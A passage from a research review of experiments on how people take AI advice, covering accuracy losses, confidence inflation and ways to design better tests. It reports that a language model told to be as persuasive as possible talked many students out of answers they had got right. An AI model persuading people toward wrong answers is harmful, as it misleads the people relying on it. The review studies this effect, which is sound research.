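Accuracy gives a better estimate of the AI's influence. It fell 14.3 points, to 31.5%, on problems where the AI was wrong. If the AI affected only the 52.8% of cases in which people consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those cases (14.3 ÷ 0.528). This is a large effect, but 27% is only about a third of the 79.8% who matched the AI.

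The second experiment provides the clearest evidence that some people do ignore AI. Of 485 participants, 170 opened the assistant once or never. Their accuracy was close to that of people without AI, and it did not differ significantly between problems the assistant would have got right and those it would have got wrong. They trusted AI less than the other participants did and enjoyed effortful thinking more, but scored about the same on a short intelligence test.

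People can also disregard advice after reading it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded students' answers to 30 two-option questions about physics, probability and similar subjects. In their third experiment, 420 students received AI advice on five of these questions. The last was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always recommended the wrong answer. Some students saw only a recommendation, while others discussed the question with a language model told to be as persuasive as possible.

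| AI's record on the first four questions | Switched after a bare recommendation | Switched after a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All right, with feedback | 25% | 67% |
| All wrong, with feedback | 6% | 21% |
| All right, no feedback | 19% | 38% |
| All wrong, no feedback | 16% | 48% |

Overall, 83% of students kept their answer when a bare recommendation contradicted it. When feedback had shown them that the AI was wrong four times in a row, 94% did. The other 6% switched, which is close to the 4% of answers that people changed without any advice in a separate experiment by Glickman and Sharot. But each figure in the table comes from only about 40 to 60 students. The questions were also hard for most people, even if each student felt sure of the one selected.

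Jones and colleagues also found that people can doubt an AI and follow it anyway. In their second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated an AI that had been wrong four times as less accurate than one that had been right four times. Yet on a final question they were unsure about, 89% ended up with the answer the unreliable AI argued for, compared with 90% for the reliable one.

Switch rates can understate the AI's influence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films and let them decline to answer. The AI's answers were almost always wrong. In the first of five experiments, people declined 36% of the questions without AI but only 6% when they could consult it. In the third, when people were not paid for accuracy, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28%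 to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Someone who would have declined without the AI has no first answer to switch from, so an experiment that forces everyone to choose would not detect this effect.

### What a sound test would need

An experiment that tests whether people ignore an AI needs a group that gets no advice, to show how people would have answered alone. It also needs wrong recommendations on easy items, because when the AI is right on an easy item, people who copy it and people who ignore it will usually give the same answer. To show which individuals changed their minds, it must record each person's answer before they see the recommendation. The main experiments each lack at least one of these features.

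| Experiment | Comparison without advice | Wrong advice on easy items | First answers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, book reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | On ambiguous phrases only | No | No |
| Suresh and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Yes | No | No |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | No | Only on items that felt easy to the student | Yes |

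On the book reviews, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 11 points on average. If the 30% of workers who said they mostly ignored the AI were right, everyone else's accuracy must have fallen by about 16 points on average, which is quite possible. But the overall averages would be the same if accuracy had fallen by 11 points in both groups, so they don't show whether these workers mostly ignored the AI.

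Researchers could check whether people who say they ignored the AI really did by randomly choosing which easy items come with wrong advice. People who truly ignore the AI will be equally accurate whether its advice is right or wrong. With 30 people who say they ignored it, each judging 20 items and getting about 85% right, this comparison could detect a difference in accuracy of roughly 8 percentage points. Asking only half of the participants to answer before seeing the advice would also show whether answering first changes how people use it.
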